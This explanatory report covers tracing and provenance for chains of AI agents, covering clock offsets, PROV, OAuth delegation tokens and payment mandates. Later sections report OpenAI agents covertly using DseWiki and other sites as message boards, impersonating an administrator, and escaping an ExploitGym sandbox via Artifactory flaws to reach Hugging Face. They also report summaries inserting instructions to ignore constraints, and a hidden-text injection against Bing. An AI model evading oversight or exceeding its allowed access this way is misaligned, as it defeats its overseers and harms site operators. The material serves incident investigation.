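Once the identifier is lost, an investigator has to match records partly by time, so they need to know how far the companies' clocks differ. They can estimate this from another call that both C and D recorded and that they have already matched. Let C send the request at t₁ and receive the reply at t₄ by its own clock. Let D receive the request at t₂ and reply at t₃ by its clock. The difference between the clocks is approximately

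θ = [(t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)] / 2

The error is at most half the time that the two messages spent travelling, which is (t₄ − t₁) − (t₃ − t₂).

For example, C sends a request at 10:00:00.0 and gets the reply at 10:00:00.4. D's log records the request at 09:59:57.1 and the reply at 09:59:57.3. The formula gives −3.0 seconds, so D's clock is 3 seconds behind C's, with an error of at most 0.1 seconds. Without this correction, the payment would seem to come before the call that caused it, and an investigator might match the call to somebody else's payment three seconds later in D's log.

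No formula helps if a company has deleted its records. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security firm LevelBlue describes investigations into employees' unapproved use of AI tools. Firewall records of connections to AI platforms are likely to disappear first, often before her team arrives. Some companies search for days before telling her team they cannot find their logs or never stored them. B's firewall would hold similar records of its agent's calls to a model provider, and B might lose them just as quickly.

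Services that might hold records of the same order keep them for different lengths of time. According to AWS's documentation in 2025, its X-Ray service kept traces for 30 days, while its CloudWatch service kept log entries indefinitely unless the customer set a limit. OpenAI kept the logs it used to detect abuse of its API for up to 30 days by default. Approved customers could get zero data retention, which excluded their prompts and the model's responses from those logs.

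Zero retention protects confidential data but removes an independent copy of what the model received. If B had such terms, only B's own records could show what its model had read before it named the supplier, and B has an interest in what they show. A customer who reports the payment after six weeks would also be too late for either 30-day period. AWS tells customers to choose a retention period that fits their investigation and compliance needs.

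### Restarting with a link

A company can protect itself from untrusted identifiers without losing the connection to its caller. It starts its own trace and stores a span link to the caller's span. OpenTelemetry describes this use of links for a service whose policy is to generate a new trace rather than trust the incoming one. If C did this, the records would look like this:

| Company | Trace ID | Connection to the previous company |
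|---|---|---|
| A | `7c1e…5c28` | None |
| B | `7c1e…5c28` | Parent: A's span |
| C | `52ad…90be` | Link: B's span in trace `7c1e…5c28` |
| D | `52ad…90be` | Parent: C's span |

An investigator who starts from D's payment can find C's span through the shared trace ID, follow its link to B's span, and continue to A. C chooses its own trace ID and makes its own sampling decision, so an outsider cannot insert spans into C's trace by guessing or copying an old ID. A forged header can still produce a false link, because C copies whatever the caller sent into the link.

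The link is stored only at C, so B does not receive C's trace ID and D does not receive A's. If C deletes the span or never samples it, no record connects the two traces.

A W3C draft (2020) proposed a response header called traceresponse to fix this. C would return its new trace ID to B, and B could store it or quote it in a support request. The current Recommendation has no such header, though W3C's 2025 charter still includes plans for a way to carry trace context in responses.

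C could also use its own trace ID internally but keep A's original ID and restore it when it calls D. D would then have the same ID as A and B. An early W3C draft from 2019 mentions this option for requests that leave a secure network, but only as an explicit decision.

AWS recommends a second identifier, which it calls a correlation ID. The application creates it and sends it alongside the trace ID in every message between agents, so it stays the same when a tracing system starts a new trace. An order number could serve as the correlation ID if B, C and D all agreed to forward and log it.

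A trace is much more likely to stay intact across handoffs if both the caller and the receiver store the identifiers that link them. Suppose each side keeps the identifiers 90% of the time, and all these outcomes are independent. The link at a handoff is then lost only if both sides lose the identifiers, which happens 1% of the time. Over five handoffs, the full trace survives in about 95% of cases (0.99⁵), compared with 59% (0.9⁵) if only the receivers store the identifiers.

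## Recording and proving who acted for whom

A trace shows which system called which, but not whether company B's agent was acting for company A's customer, for B, or for both. A company can record that relationship itself, or it can keep a signed token showing that someone authorized it.

### The PROV vocabulary

PROV is the W3C's standard model for provenance and has been a Recommendation since April 2013. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) describes what happened in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, an order or one version of a web page. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. A PROV agent is anything that bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another PROV agent's activity. The customer, company B and B's purchasing agent are all PROV agents, although only the purchasing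 agent is an AI system.

The table gives the running example as ten PROV statements. The prefix on each identifier shows whose it is (`b:` for company B, `web:` for the public page), and a lone hyphen means that nobody recorded the time.

| Statement | In plain words |
|---|---|
| `wasAttributedTo(web:page-v7, e:agent)` | E's agent bears some responsibility for version 7 of the page |
| `used(b:ordering, web:page-v7, -)` | The ordering made use of that version |
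| `wasAssociatedWith(b:ordering, b:agent)` | B's agent had a role in the ordering |
| `actedOnBehalfOf(b:agent, a:assistant, b:ordering)` | In the ordering, B's agent acted for A's assistant |
| `actedOnBehalfOf(a:assistant, a:customer, b:ordering)` | A's assistant acted for the customer |
| `wasGeneratedBy(b:order, b:ordering, -)` | The ordering produced the order |
| `wasDerivedFrom(c:instruction, b:order)` | C's payment instruction came from the order |
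| `wasAttributedTo(c:instruction, c:server)` | C's server bears some responsibility for the instruction |
| `used(d:payment, c:instruction, -)` | The payment made use of the instruction |
| `wasAssociatedWith(d:payment, d:api)` | D's API had a role in the payment |

The statements name version 7 because a PROV entity has fixed aspects. If E's agent edits the page again, the new text is a different entity, so an investigator can tell which text B's agent read.

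The table has no statement that the order was derived from the page. Moreau and Missier explain the difference between use and derivation with an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The artist used the paint, but the painting was not derived from it. PROV leaves that judgment to whoever writes the record, so B could add `wasDerivedFrom(b:order, web:page-v7)` to blame E, or omit it to hide that it had trusted a public page.

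### What acting on someone's behalf leaves open

Delegation gives a PROV agent authority and responsibility for an activity, while the party it acts for keeps some responsibility for the outcome. Moreau and Missier's example is a student who acts for a supervisor, who acts for the department chair, who acts for the university. All of them are responsible in some way, but the record does not specify "who bears responsibility and to what degree".

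So the two delegation statements in the table make the customer, A's assistant and B's agent all partly responsible for the order, but they don't record how any loss would be shared, such as whether A agreed to bear 90% of it or none. Whoever writes a statement may add a type to it, such as "contract", but the statement still won't include the contract's terms.

PROV also has no relation for exceeding one's authority. The closest concept is a plan, an entity that a PROV agent relied on during an activity. B could write `wasAssociatedWith(b:ordering, b:agent, a:instructions)`, where the last item is the message that A sent. If that message contained "same supplier as last time", an investigator could compare it with the order and conclude that B's agent exceeded its authority. The investigator would need a term from outside PROV to record that conclusion, and PROV allows such terms.

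PROV lets a delegate appoint itself. Its definition covers delegation "by itself or by another agent", and Moreau and Missier extend it to a representative acting on altruistic initiative. B could therefore record, in valid PROV, that its agent acted for A's assistant when A had asked for nothing. When the W3C's working group argued about this wording, Simon Miles wrote to its mailing list in May 2012 that he did not understand the phrase about self-appointment, and that the relation should concern shared responsibility rather than authority. The published definition keeps the phrase and mentions both authority and responsibility.

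### Adding prompts and models to PROV

PROV is older than today's AI agents and has no terms for prompts or language models. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It defines an AI agent as a type of PROV agent, and each tool run and language model call as an activity. A model call uses a prompt and produces a response, and the PROV relation wasInformedBy links a tool run to the model call that informed it.

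The model's concept of a tool comes from MCP. Because MCP tools have defined inputs and outputs, a developer can capture both by adding one line above the tool's code. A wrapper around the language model records its prompt, response and settings.

Souza and colleagues applied this to a system for 3D printing metal parts at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors at the laboratory's manufacturing facility measure each layer as the printer lays it down. A physics model at its supercomputing facility predicts the effects of several control options, and another program scores them. An agent that calls GPT-4o then chooses an option for the next layer. Each choice feeds into later ones, so a single error could spread through a print with thousands of layers.

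The records let a researcher ask five questions:

- What led to a given decision, all the way back to the first sensor data?
- Which options did the agent have for a layer, how did they score, and what reasons did the model give?
- What prompt and response lay behind a surprising decision?
- How did a decision affect later steps?
- Where did bad data originate, and what did it affect?

B's engineers could ask the same questions about the wrong payment. They could start from the order, retrieve the prompt that contained the page's text, and then search forward for other orders that used the same text.

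The evaluation was preliminary. The live link between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so Souza and colleagues ran their queries on a workflow that imitates the real one. Their software stored only each agent's identifier and name, although the model can hold other details, such as the versions of the agent's tools.

A greater limitation for companies A to D is that both facilities belong to Oak Ridge, and a central service gathers their records into one database. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying design, in which every component needs access to a shared message hub and all messages follow a common format. Scientists working on the same experiment have good reason to accept that, but company B would be sending its prompts to a database that its suppliers could search.

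### Relations that PROV lacks

Souza and colleagues add new types to PROV but mostly keep its relations. Wang and colleagues define nine relations for agents' records and compare each with PROV.

| Relation | Counterpart in PROV | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Use, Generate, Derive | The same relations | The ordering uses the page and produces the order |
| Depend-on | Usage, in a weaker form | Without the page, B's agent would have named another supplier |
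| Trigger | Communication, in a weaker form | C calls D because B's order arrived |
| Update | Revision, in a weaker form | B's agent replaces the supplier stored in its memory |
| Invalidate | Invalidation, which in PROV ends an entity's existence | B keeps its copy of the page but marks it as unusable |
| Support, Contradict | None | The page gives good evidence for the supplier, or an old invoice conflicts with it |

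B's software can log that the agent read the page, but not that the agent depended on it. Someone has to test for dependence, for example by rerunning the agent without the page. Wang and colleagues therefore class responsibility claims as inferences, and put an agent's own account of its reasons in a separate, weaker class called declarations.

Wang and colleagues treat delegation as a step in a run, like a tool call, and none of their nine relations corresponds to PROV's actedOnBehalfOf. Their relations could help an investigator establish what changed the agent's choice of supplier, but the investigator would still need actedOnBehalfOf to state whom the agent was choosing for.

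### Linking records without merging them

Each company in the chain would write its own statements. PROV groups statements into named sets called bundles. A bundle is itself an entity, so a record can attribute B's bundle to B. Moreau and Missier show how an aggregator could merge one bundle from Bob and one from Alice into a third and record that it derives from both. But in their example, the merged bundle no longer shows whether Bob or Alice made each statement, which would matter to companies in a dispute.

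The alternative is to leave the bundles where they are and link them. In *Linking Across Provenance Bundles* (2013), Moreau and Lebo describe bundles as independent and add a relation called Mention that lets one party's description of an entity refer to a description in another party's bundle. C could describe the order it received as a more specific version of the order in B's bundle, so an investigator would know which record to request from B.

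A companion document, *PROV-AQ* (Moreau, Hartig and colleagues, 2013), explains how to find that record. The record's address goes in an HTTP header sent with the thing the record describes. When B's agent fetched the page about suppliers, the reply could have included a link to the page's history, where B might have learned that E's agent had edited the page.

The reply could also contain an address for a "pingback". B would send that address a link to its own record, and the page's publisher would find out that somebody had used the page to place an order. This is one of the few ways E's side of the chain could learn about B's side. The pingback would also reveal B's business to a stranger, and Moreau and colleagues admit that they have no easy way to deal with spammers who send false links.

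PROV-AQ is a W3C Note, a status that does not imply endorsement by the W3C's members. It warns that provenance records may be incorrect and that records from different providers may contradict each other. It also notes that a page's history may need access controls even if the page is public.

A more complete design comes from medical research, where hospitals, biobanks and computing groups each hold part of a sample's history. *Lightweight Distributed Provenance Model for Complex Real–world Environments* (Wittner, Mascia and colleagues, 2022) proposes a model in which every organization keeps its own bundle of provenance records and links it to its neighbours' bundles through connectors. A connector represents an object that one organization sends to another. Both organizations record the connector under the same identifier, and each adds the name of the other's bundle and the address of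 a service that can supply that bundle.

Applied to the order, the model would work like this:

1. B's bundle contains a connector for the order, which points forward to C's bundle.
2. C's bundle contains a connector with the same identifier, which points back to B's.
3. C and D link their bundles in the same way through the payment instruction.
4. An investigator who starts from the payment follows the connectors back and asks each company for its bundle.

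The connectors and the short paths between them form a "backbone" with the same structure in every bundle. Sensitive details branch off the backbone, so a program can follow the chain from D to B without reading them. B could show an investigator that the order passed through its systems while withholding its prompts.

B may finish and sign its bundle before C's exists. If B later edited the bundle to add a link to C's, the signature would no longer match. Wittner and colleagues instead have each organization issue a new version, keep the old one, and maintain a separate list of versions.

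Their model also allows for a company that keeps no provenance. If C had no bundle, a "jump connector" could link D's bundle directly to B's. In the medical case, a group training an AI model could use one to point to the hospital where the samples originated. An outsider without permission to read the hospital's bundle could still confirm that it exists, which is some evidence that the data are not fabricated. This would be harder for the companies in our example, because D has never heard of B and would need someone to supply the identifier of B's bundle.

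Wittner and colleagues tried the model on a research project that began with prostate biopsies and ended with an AI model for detecting tumours. They designed a bundle for each of the project's six steps but automated record-keeping for only the three computational ones.

Their work became the conceptual basis of ISO 23494. According to BBMRI-ERIC, the biobanking organization whose researchers developed the model, Part 1 first appeared in 2023 as a technical specification. ISO (2026) published it as a full international standard in June and published Part 2, the common provenance model, the same month. The standard applies to biotechnology and excludes material and data used for medical diagnosis and therapy. It was not written for companies that run purchasing agents, but they could copy its design.

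### One token for A, B and C

Any company can write a PROV statement about any other, so an investigator needs a digital signature to prove a delegation. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check.

In OAuth, the common standard for giving one application limited access to another, an authorization server issues the application a short-lived credential called an access token, which is often signed. RFC 8693, which the IETF published in January 2020, lets a system exchange one token for another and defines an `act` claim that names whoever is acting for the token's subject.

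Suppose that all four companies trust the same authorization server. A's assistant sends B a token with the customer as subject and A as actor. B's agent presents this token and its own credential to the server, which issues a new token. The customer remains the subject, B becomes the actor, and A moves one level down. C repeats the exchange before it calls D, and D receives a token with these contents:

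```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example",
  "aud": "https://api.company-d.example",
  "sub": "customer-5519",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "exp": 1791367500,
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://company-c.example/tool-server",
    "act": {
      "sub": "https://company-b.example/purchasing-agent",
      "act": {
        "sub": "https://company-a.example/assistant"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor, C, is making the call. B acted before C, and A before B. The token is valid only at D (`aud`) and only until 10:05 UTC on 7 October 2026 (`exp`). If D stores the token, D's records will contain the two names missing from its default log.

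Under RFC 8693, D must base its access decision on the token's top-level claims and the current actor, and treat the earlier actors as information only. So D could not rely on the standard to block every payment that had passed through B.

The signature proves that the authorization server issued this list and that nobody has changed it since. A and B do not sign their own entries, so the list is only as reliable as the server's checks. The optional `may_act` claim can strengthen those checks by naming in advance who may act for the subject. If the customer's original token named A's assistant in that claim, the server could refuse anyone else who asked to act for the customer.

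The token proves little about the instruction. Its `payments:create` scope would cover a payment to either supplier. RFC 9396, an OAuth extension from 2023, lets a token carry structured details such as an amount and a payee, but someone has to fill them in correctly. If B's agent has already chosen the wrong supplier, a token with that supplier's name will pass every check.

Companies can also use token exchange for impersonation. The new token then identifies the customer but has no `act` claim, so D cannot tell that an agent was involved. An ordinary access token works for anyone who holds it, so a valid token in D's records does not by itself rule out that the token was stolen.

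An investigator who checks the token months later needs the public key that was in use when the server signed it. Servers replace their keys from time to time, so D should keep that public key with the token.

The four companies would probably use different authorization servers. In an IETF draft on identity chaining, B's server issues a signed grant, and C's server accepts the grant and issues its own token. C's server may change or remove claims, for instance to protect the customer's privacy. The chain of actors could therefore lose entries at the same boundaries where companies restart traces.

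### Transaction tokens stop at the border

A single call to C may pass through a dozen of C's internal services. Transaction tokens, defined in another IETF draft, are designed for this. When the order arrives, C's token service issues a short-lived signed token containing the requester's identity, the details of the request and a unique transaction identifier. Every internal service receives the token and can check that nobody has altered its contents.

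The token's audience is a trust domain, the group of systems that accept the same token service. For C, this would normally mean its own systems. The draft does not allow a token for one domain to be used as a credential in another, so C would need a different token to call D.

Transaction tokens can therefore prove that C's payment service acted on the request that C's front end received. If the signed details included the supplier's name, that would settle whether C changed the name internally. The tokens cannot show what B asked for before the order reached C, or what D did afterwards.

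### Credentials and identifiers for agents

An `act` claim names B's agent but gives no other information about it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes sending three linked tokens together. One identifies the user, another describes the agent, and the third, the delegation token, gives the agent permission to act for that user within stated limits. The user signs the delegation token. The signature shows that the user's key was used to approve this agent, which makes the token stronger evidence than a list compiled by a server.

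The limits are difficult to set because customers state their wishes in ordinary language, while software enforces rules about specific resources and actions. South and colleagues suggest using a language model to translate the customer's words into rules that a person can review. If the model mistakenly translated "reorder the part" into permission to use any supplier, the signature would protect that mistaken rule from alteration.

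In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) focus more on telling outsiders whom they are dealing with. They would give each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, an identifier linked to information that others can look up, which might include safety certifications, past incidents, and whom to contact if the system malfunctions. They think identifiers are most justified where a system can have a large effect on the world, such as in financial transactions.

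An identifier for the instance is more useful here than one for the product, because B may run thousands of copies of its purchasing agent at once and an investigator needs to find the copy that read E's page. But an identifier alone doesn't prove which instance acted, since another program could copy it. Chan and colleagues also recognize a privacy risk, because an identifier that follows an agent can reveal its user's activities.

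### Signed requests from bots

E's agent has no delegation from the customer, so it would not appear in any token in the chain. A signature on its web requests could still identify its operator. Web Bot Auth, a set of IETF drafts, applies a 2024 standard for signing HTTP messages (RFC 9421) to requests from bots. The operator publishes its public keys at a known web address, and the bot signs each request with a matching secret key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests this way in 2025.

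If E did the same, the website could check the signature on the edit against E's published keys and store the result. It could identify B's agent as the reader of the page the same way. Neither signature would show which customer or task its agent was serving.

The signature covers only the parts of the request that the bot chose to sign. In the basic form, these include the website's name and a short period of validity. That proves that a holder of E's key sent the site a request at about that time, but not what the edit contained. To prove the contents, the bot must also sign a digest of the request's body, a short value that changes if the text does.

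### Payment mandates

Payment mandates come closest to the question in the wrong-supplier case, because they record what the customer agreed to buy. They are part of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in September 2025. A mandate is a signed record that software can check, and the protocol has three types:

- **Intent mandate:** The customer sets conditions for a purchase in advance, such as the product, the permitted merchants and an expiry date.
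- **Cart mandate:** The customer approves specific items at a specific price from a specific merchant.
- **Payment mandate:** The bank and the payment network learn that an agent took part, and whether the customer was present.

If A's customer had signed an intent mandate that listed only the old supplier, software could have blocked a payment to anyone else, or the customer could have used the mandate afterwards to show that the payment was unauthorized. If the customer had left the list of merchants empty, the mandate would have counted in B's favour.

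A mandate proves that someone used the customer's key to approve certain terms, but not that the customer understood them. A customer might sign a cart mandate without noticing that it names the wrong supplier, and B could then cite the signature as evidence that the customer had accepted the change.

### Which of these are finished standards

Only the general-purpose standards for token exchange, detailed permissions and HTTP signatures are complete. IETF drafts change often, so the table gives a date for each status.

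| Method | Who signs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693) | The authorization server | Proposed Standard, January 2020 |
| Detailed permissions in tokens (RFC 9396) | The authorization server | Proposed Standard, May 2023 |
| Identity chaining across domains | Each domain's authorization server | IETF working-group draft, 2025 |
| Transaction tokens | One trust domain's token service | IETF working-group draft, 2025 |
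| Delegation tokens (South and colleagues) | The user | Research proposal, January 2025 |
| Identifiers for AI systems (Chan and colleagues) | Depends on the implementation | Research proposal, 2024 |
| HTTP message signatures (RFC 9421) | The sender of the message | Proposed Standard, February 2024 |
| Web Bot Auth | The bot's operator | IETF drafts, 2025 |
| AP2 payment mandates | The customer, and the merchant for a cart | Open protocol from Google, September 2025 |

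"Proposed Standard" is the IETF's first level of approval, and many widely used internet standards never move beyond it.

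## Interactions through shared environments

A shared environment is a place that several systems can read and write, such as the public page about suppliers. E's agent edited that page on 2 October, and B's agent fetched it on 7 October while working on the order. The trace from A to D leaves out E's edit, which belongs to a different trace, because no request went from E's agent to B's.

Passing on a trace ID would not help much. Even if E's agent sent one with its edit, the website's operator would have no reason to send it to everyone who later opened the page.

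### The missing edge

To connect E's agent to the payment, an investigator needs a record of the write, the version of the page that it produced, and a record of the read:

```
E's agent --write--> page, version 7 --read--> B's agent --> C --> D
         2 Oct, 14:10               7 Oct, 09:58
```

PROV can express both steps through its wasGeneratedBy and used relations, but somebody has to record them first. If the website saved version v at time t(v) and the next version at t(v+1), a reader who fetched the page at time r received version v when

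t(v) ≤ r < t(v+1)

This works if the reader received the live page rather than an older cached copy, and if no edit falls so close to r that a clock error could change the answer.

Agents can influence each other through shared environments in several ways. They may leave messages for each other. Text may also influence an agent that reads it, whether or not the writer intended that. In markets and queues, many small actions combine into a price or a delay that affects everyone.

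### Messages on DseWiki

DseWiki, a German-language wiki for software developers, is about 25 years old and had received only 20 edits in the past decade. Between May and July 2026, AI agents made about 17,000 edits to it under more than 3,700 names they gave themselves. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on collusion.wiki by Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers, presents the evidence and counts about 18,000 posts across DseWiki and the other sites the agents used. Some press reports, such as dpa-AFX's *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*, attribute all 18,000 to DseWiki.

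The researchers think the agents were working on timed web-research tasks inside OpenAI, either in training or in a test. Tasks usually had five questions. An agent had plenty of time for the first question but perhaps only a minute for each later one. Many agents got questions that others had already answered, so an answer left on the wiki could save another agent a lot of time. OpenAI had apparently meant the agents to read the web without writing to it.

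The dates below come from collusion.wiki, except the date of the 2 June clean-up, which comes from Willison's timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 May | Agents make their first successful edits, mostly lists of links |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the pages and removes them as spam |
| 16 June | Activity surges, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
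| 19 June | An agent posts a backup page after noticing that the administrator is deleting pages |
| 21 June | Network addresses linked to OpenAI first visit the wiki |
| 22 June | The edits stop, apart from a few on 1 and 2 July |
| 26 June | 33 addresses linked to OpenAI visit on one day |

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". Names alone are weak evidence of who runs an account, since anyone can choose one. Some of the agents posed as one of the wiki's administrators by using a nearly identical username.

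The network addresses are better evidence. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses to train and run models. Many other companies use Azure, so the researchers checked which addresses had requested the pages. Within minutes of an edit from Azure, the same page usually received requests from addresses that OpenAI lists as belonging to ChatGPT's page-fetching tool. The researchers counted 380,901 requests from those addresses in June.

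Together, the edit history and the visitor log supplied the missing edge, but only between groups of agents. The reads came from a shared tool's addresses, which alone do not show which agent read which message.

The researchers also found visits from 13 addresses in blocks registered to OpenAI, beginning on 21 June. They infer that employees discovered the activity and stopped it the next day. The timing is consistent with this, but the addresses cannot show what anyone at OpenAI did after looking at the wiki.

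Much of the evidence had already disappeared from public view. At the peak, the administrator was deleting about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400, according to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*. But the wiki's software keeps every edit longer than 64 characters, even after someone deletes the page. The researchers used this history to rebuild most of the deleted pages, and only a few are unrecoverable.

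The researchers could see what the agents posted but not their models' reasoning, which OpenAI holds. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) could quote such reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, their report on the message board in the Hugging Face intrusion, because they worked inside OpenAI's offices.

### What OpenAI accepted and disputed

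OpenAI objected to calling the activity hacking and said it had not reviewed the report before publication, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*. The day after the report appeared, the company acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In its statement, printed in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company described the "wiki incident" as one "where our agents wrote to several internet sites".

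The statement settles whose agents they were, but it did not confirm the number of edits or the impersonation of an administrator. Nolan notes that OpenAI also did not say when it had learned of the activity. The company denied unnamed insiders' claim that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI later said it had stayed silent because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

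On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on unexpected model behaviour. One describes models that used an internal software repository as a message board while looking for missing files.

### Further sites

After the report came out, other people searched for the same agents on other sites. Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* reviews the findings of six individuals or groups, who all put the number of further sites above ten. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18, and Von Arx's group counted 23. The sites included a chemistry wiki set up by a high school teacher and link shorteners run by two universities. Reuters could not verify each claim. OpenAI did not directly address the number of sites, but said it had found nothing else on the scale or severity of the Hugging Face breach.

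The investigators had no shared trace ID, so they matched messages by their content. They looked for identical strings, similar usernames and the same obscure questions, such as ones about cancer rates in Iowa. Inc. Russia reports that Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer, linked a Polish text-sharing site to a games wiki because the agents had posted the same file and folder numbers on both.

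Such a match is stronger evidence the rarer the string is. Two unrelated agents would almost never invent the same long code, but they might post the same document number if both had to find that document. A match is more convincing if the messages also appeared at about the same time and used the same unusual phrasing.

Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, later found agent activity from before the wiki episode in the public records of a service that scans web addresses. The activity dates from 6 March onward, with weaker signs from November 2025. They link some of it to the DseWiki agents based on its targets, tactics and timing, including its collapse on the day the wiki edits stopped. Since the service also offers private scans, they cannot rule out activity that left no public record.

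### Text that steers its reader

In March 2023, Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, added invisible text to his web page asking Bing's chatbot to describe him as a time travel expert, and it did. Riedl had a record of his edit, and Microsoft may have had a record of the chatbot's visit, but no trace connected the two records. People know about the link because Riedl announced it.

Text can also steer an agent without anyone intending it to. When a model's working text grows too long, the model may summarize it and continue from the summary. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes 27 summaries in which an unreleased OpenAI model inserted unrelated instructions, including some to disregard its normal constraints. NDTV quotes one passage: "You do not answer to corporations or governments."

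Here, the summary served the same function as the web page. The model wrote it during one stretch of work and read it during the next. OpenAI had records of both the writing and the reading, so it could find the affected summaries. If E's agent had written a similar instruction on the page about suppliers, B would have had only the text its agent read, with no record of who wrote it.

### Markets and queues

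On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered in well under an hour. A joint report published that September by two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, describes a program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts for an investment firm at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. Other firms' programs were rapidly buying and reselling contracts among themselves. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster.

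Each of these programs read the state of the market and changed it by trading, but none instructed another. Thousands of trades together produced the shared value, so an investigator would probably not find one decisive write. The regulators could reconstruct the sequence because exchanges keep detailed records of orders and trades.

A server can also fail when many agents use it at once. According to the collusion.wiki timeline, the server that supplied software packages to OpenAI's agents failed under their load between 4 and 6 July 2026, and the company had to rebuild it. In such a case, the harm may come from many agents that each made only ordinary requests.

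### Version histories and read logs

A version history records each write and the stored text. Storage is cheap for a wiki. The bigger problem is that deleted material remains available, including spam, personal details and leaked passwords. If a site erases an old version to protect someone's privacy, it may also erase evidence. It could keep the time of the edit and a hash of the text, so that anyone with a copy of the erased version could show that the copy is genuine.

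The history does not show who read a version. Finding that out requires a read log, which can be much longer than the history. ChatGPT's tool made 380,901 requests in June, more than 20 times the number of edits that agents made to DseWiki in the whole episode.

Read logs are also a serious privacy risk, because they record what everyone looks at. The log on DseWiki was public, and the researchers warned their readers that opening the site would publish their network addresses. The same kind of log on a medical site could reveal who had read about a disease.

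Logs can also expose secrets. Inc. Russia reports that DeGraff found more than 200 requests to an FBI crime database in the public statistics for one of Vanderbilt University's short links, some of which contained a working access key. He informed the FBI and the university instead of publishing the key.

A site could reduce the risk by keeping its read log private, deleting entries after a few weeks, or recording only automated visitors that identify themselves. Each option would leave investigators with less evidence. For example, an agent that breaks its instructions may not identify itself, and entries may be deleted before an investigator looks for them.

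Even a complete read log can miss a connection. B's agent might read a search engine's copy of the page, which would not appear in the site's log. Willison also raises the possibility that training may have built knowledge of DseWiki into the model itself, so that new agents could find the wiki without reading anything first. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

### Content hashes in the reader's log

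B could keep the record of the read itself. Whenever its agent fetched a page, B's software would compute a hash of the text and store it with the address, the time and the trace ID of the current order:

```
2026-10-07T09:58:12Z  parts-wiki.example/hx-204  sha256:9f2c…41d7  trace:7c1e…5c28
```

An investigator would then compute the hash of each version in the page's history and look for a match. A match identifies the version the agent read, even if the clocks disagree or the agent received a cached copy. The website also doesn't need to log its readers.

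The hashes take little storage. If B's agents read 40 pages for each of a million orders, the hashes take up 1.28 gigabytes at 32 bytes each. Saving the pages themselves, at 50 kilobytes each, would take 2 terabytes.

But a hash cannot be turned back into text. If the website deletes that version and nobody else has a copy, B can prove only that it read something. B might therefore save the full text of pages that affect a payment. Many pages also contain a changing date or advertisement, which would change the hash on every visit. B would need to remove these parts before computing the hash and record how it did so.

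### Signed writes

A version history often identifies a writer only by a self-chosen name and a network address. Signed edits, like the signed requests that some bots already send, would tie version 7 to E. They would also expose anyone posing as an administrator, if the real administrators signed their own edits too.

The agents on DseWiki would have had little reason to sign their requests, since they were not meant to write at all. A signature would be more reliable if the operator's network added it to every outgoing request, whatever the agent did. Even this method would fail if an agent found another route to the internet.

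A website could refuse unsigned edits, but that would shut out people who want to contribute anonymously or don't have a key. DseWiki has required a password from anyone who edits it since early September, according to ifun.de's *Ki-Agenten entdecken deutsches Wiki als Kommunikationskanal*. This is simpler than requiring signatures but has a similar drawback.

### Provenance labels in agent memory

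B's agent may not have read the page while processing this order. It might have read the page on 5 October for another customer, saved a note that the supplier sells the part, and used that note on 7 October. The order's trace would then contain no visit to the page. A provenance label on the note could fill this gap by recording the page's address, a hash of its text, the time the agent read it, and the trace containing that read.

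Labels are easy to attach to a copied fact but hard to maintain when a model rewrites its notes. If a model merges two notes, the software usually cannot determine which source each sentence came from. Keeping every label from both notes is the cautious choice, but the number of labels per note can double with each round of merging. After ten rounds, one note could have labels for 1,024 pages, most of them irrelevant to any particular order.

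Labels can also leak information between customers. If B showed A the full history of a note, A might learn that another customer had been looking for the same part. B would have to restrict access to the labels as carefully as to the orders.

A coarser label that marks each passage as coming from the user, the operator, an outside page or the model itself would require fewer resources and could still help with cases like OpenAI's summaries. Software could then stop the model from treating its own summary or an outside page as an instruction from the user. In the wrong-payment case, B could keep detailed labels only for facts that determine where money goes, such as a supplier's name and account number.

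## How records were matched after agent incidents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. No trace ID linked the two companies' records, so the companies, like the researchers who studied DseWiki, had to match records using whatever the agents had left behind.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment that it meant to keep off the open internet. OpenAI hosted Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog, on its own servers, and the agents could install software packages only through that store. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents found flaws in the store, reached the internet through it, and went to Hugging Face for material related to their test.

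### Two investigations of one intrusion

| July 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
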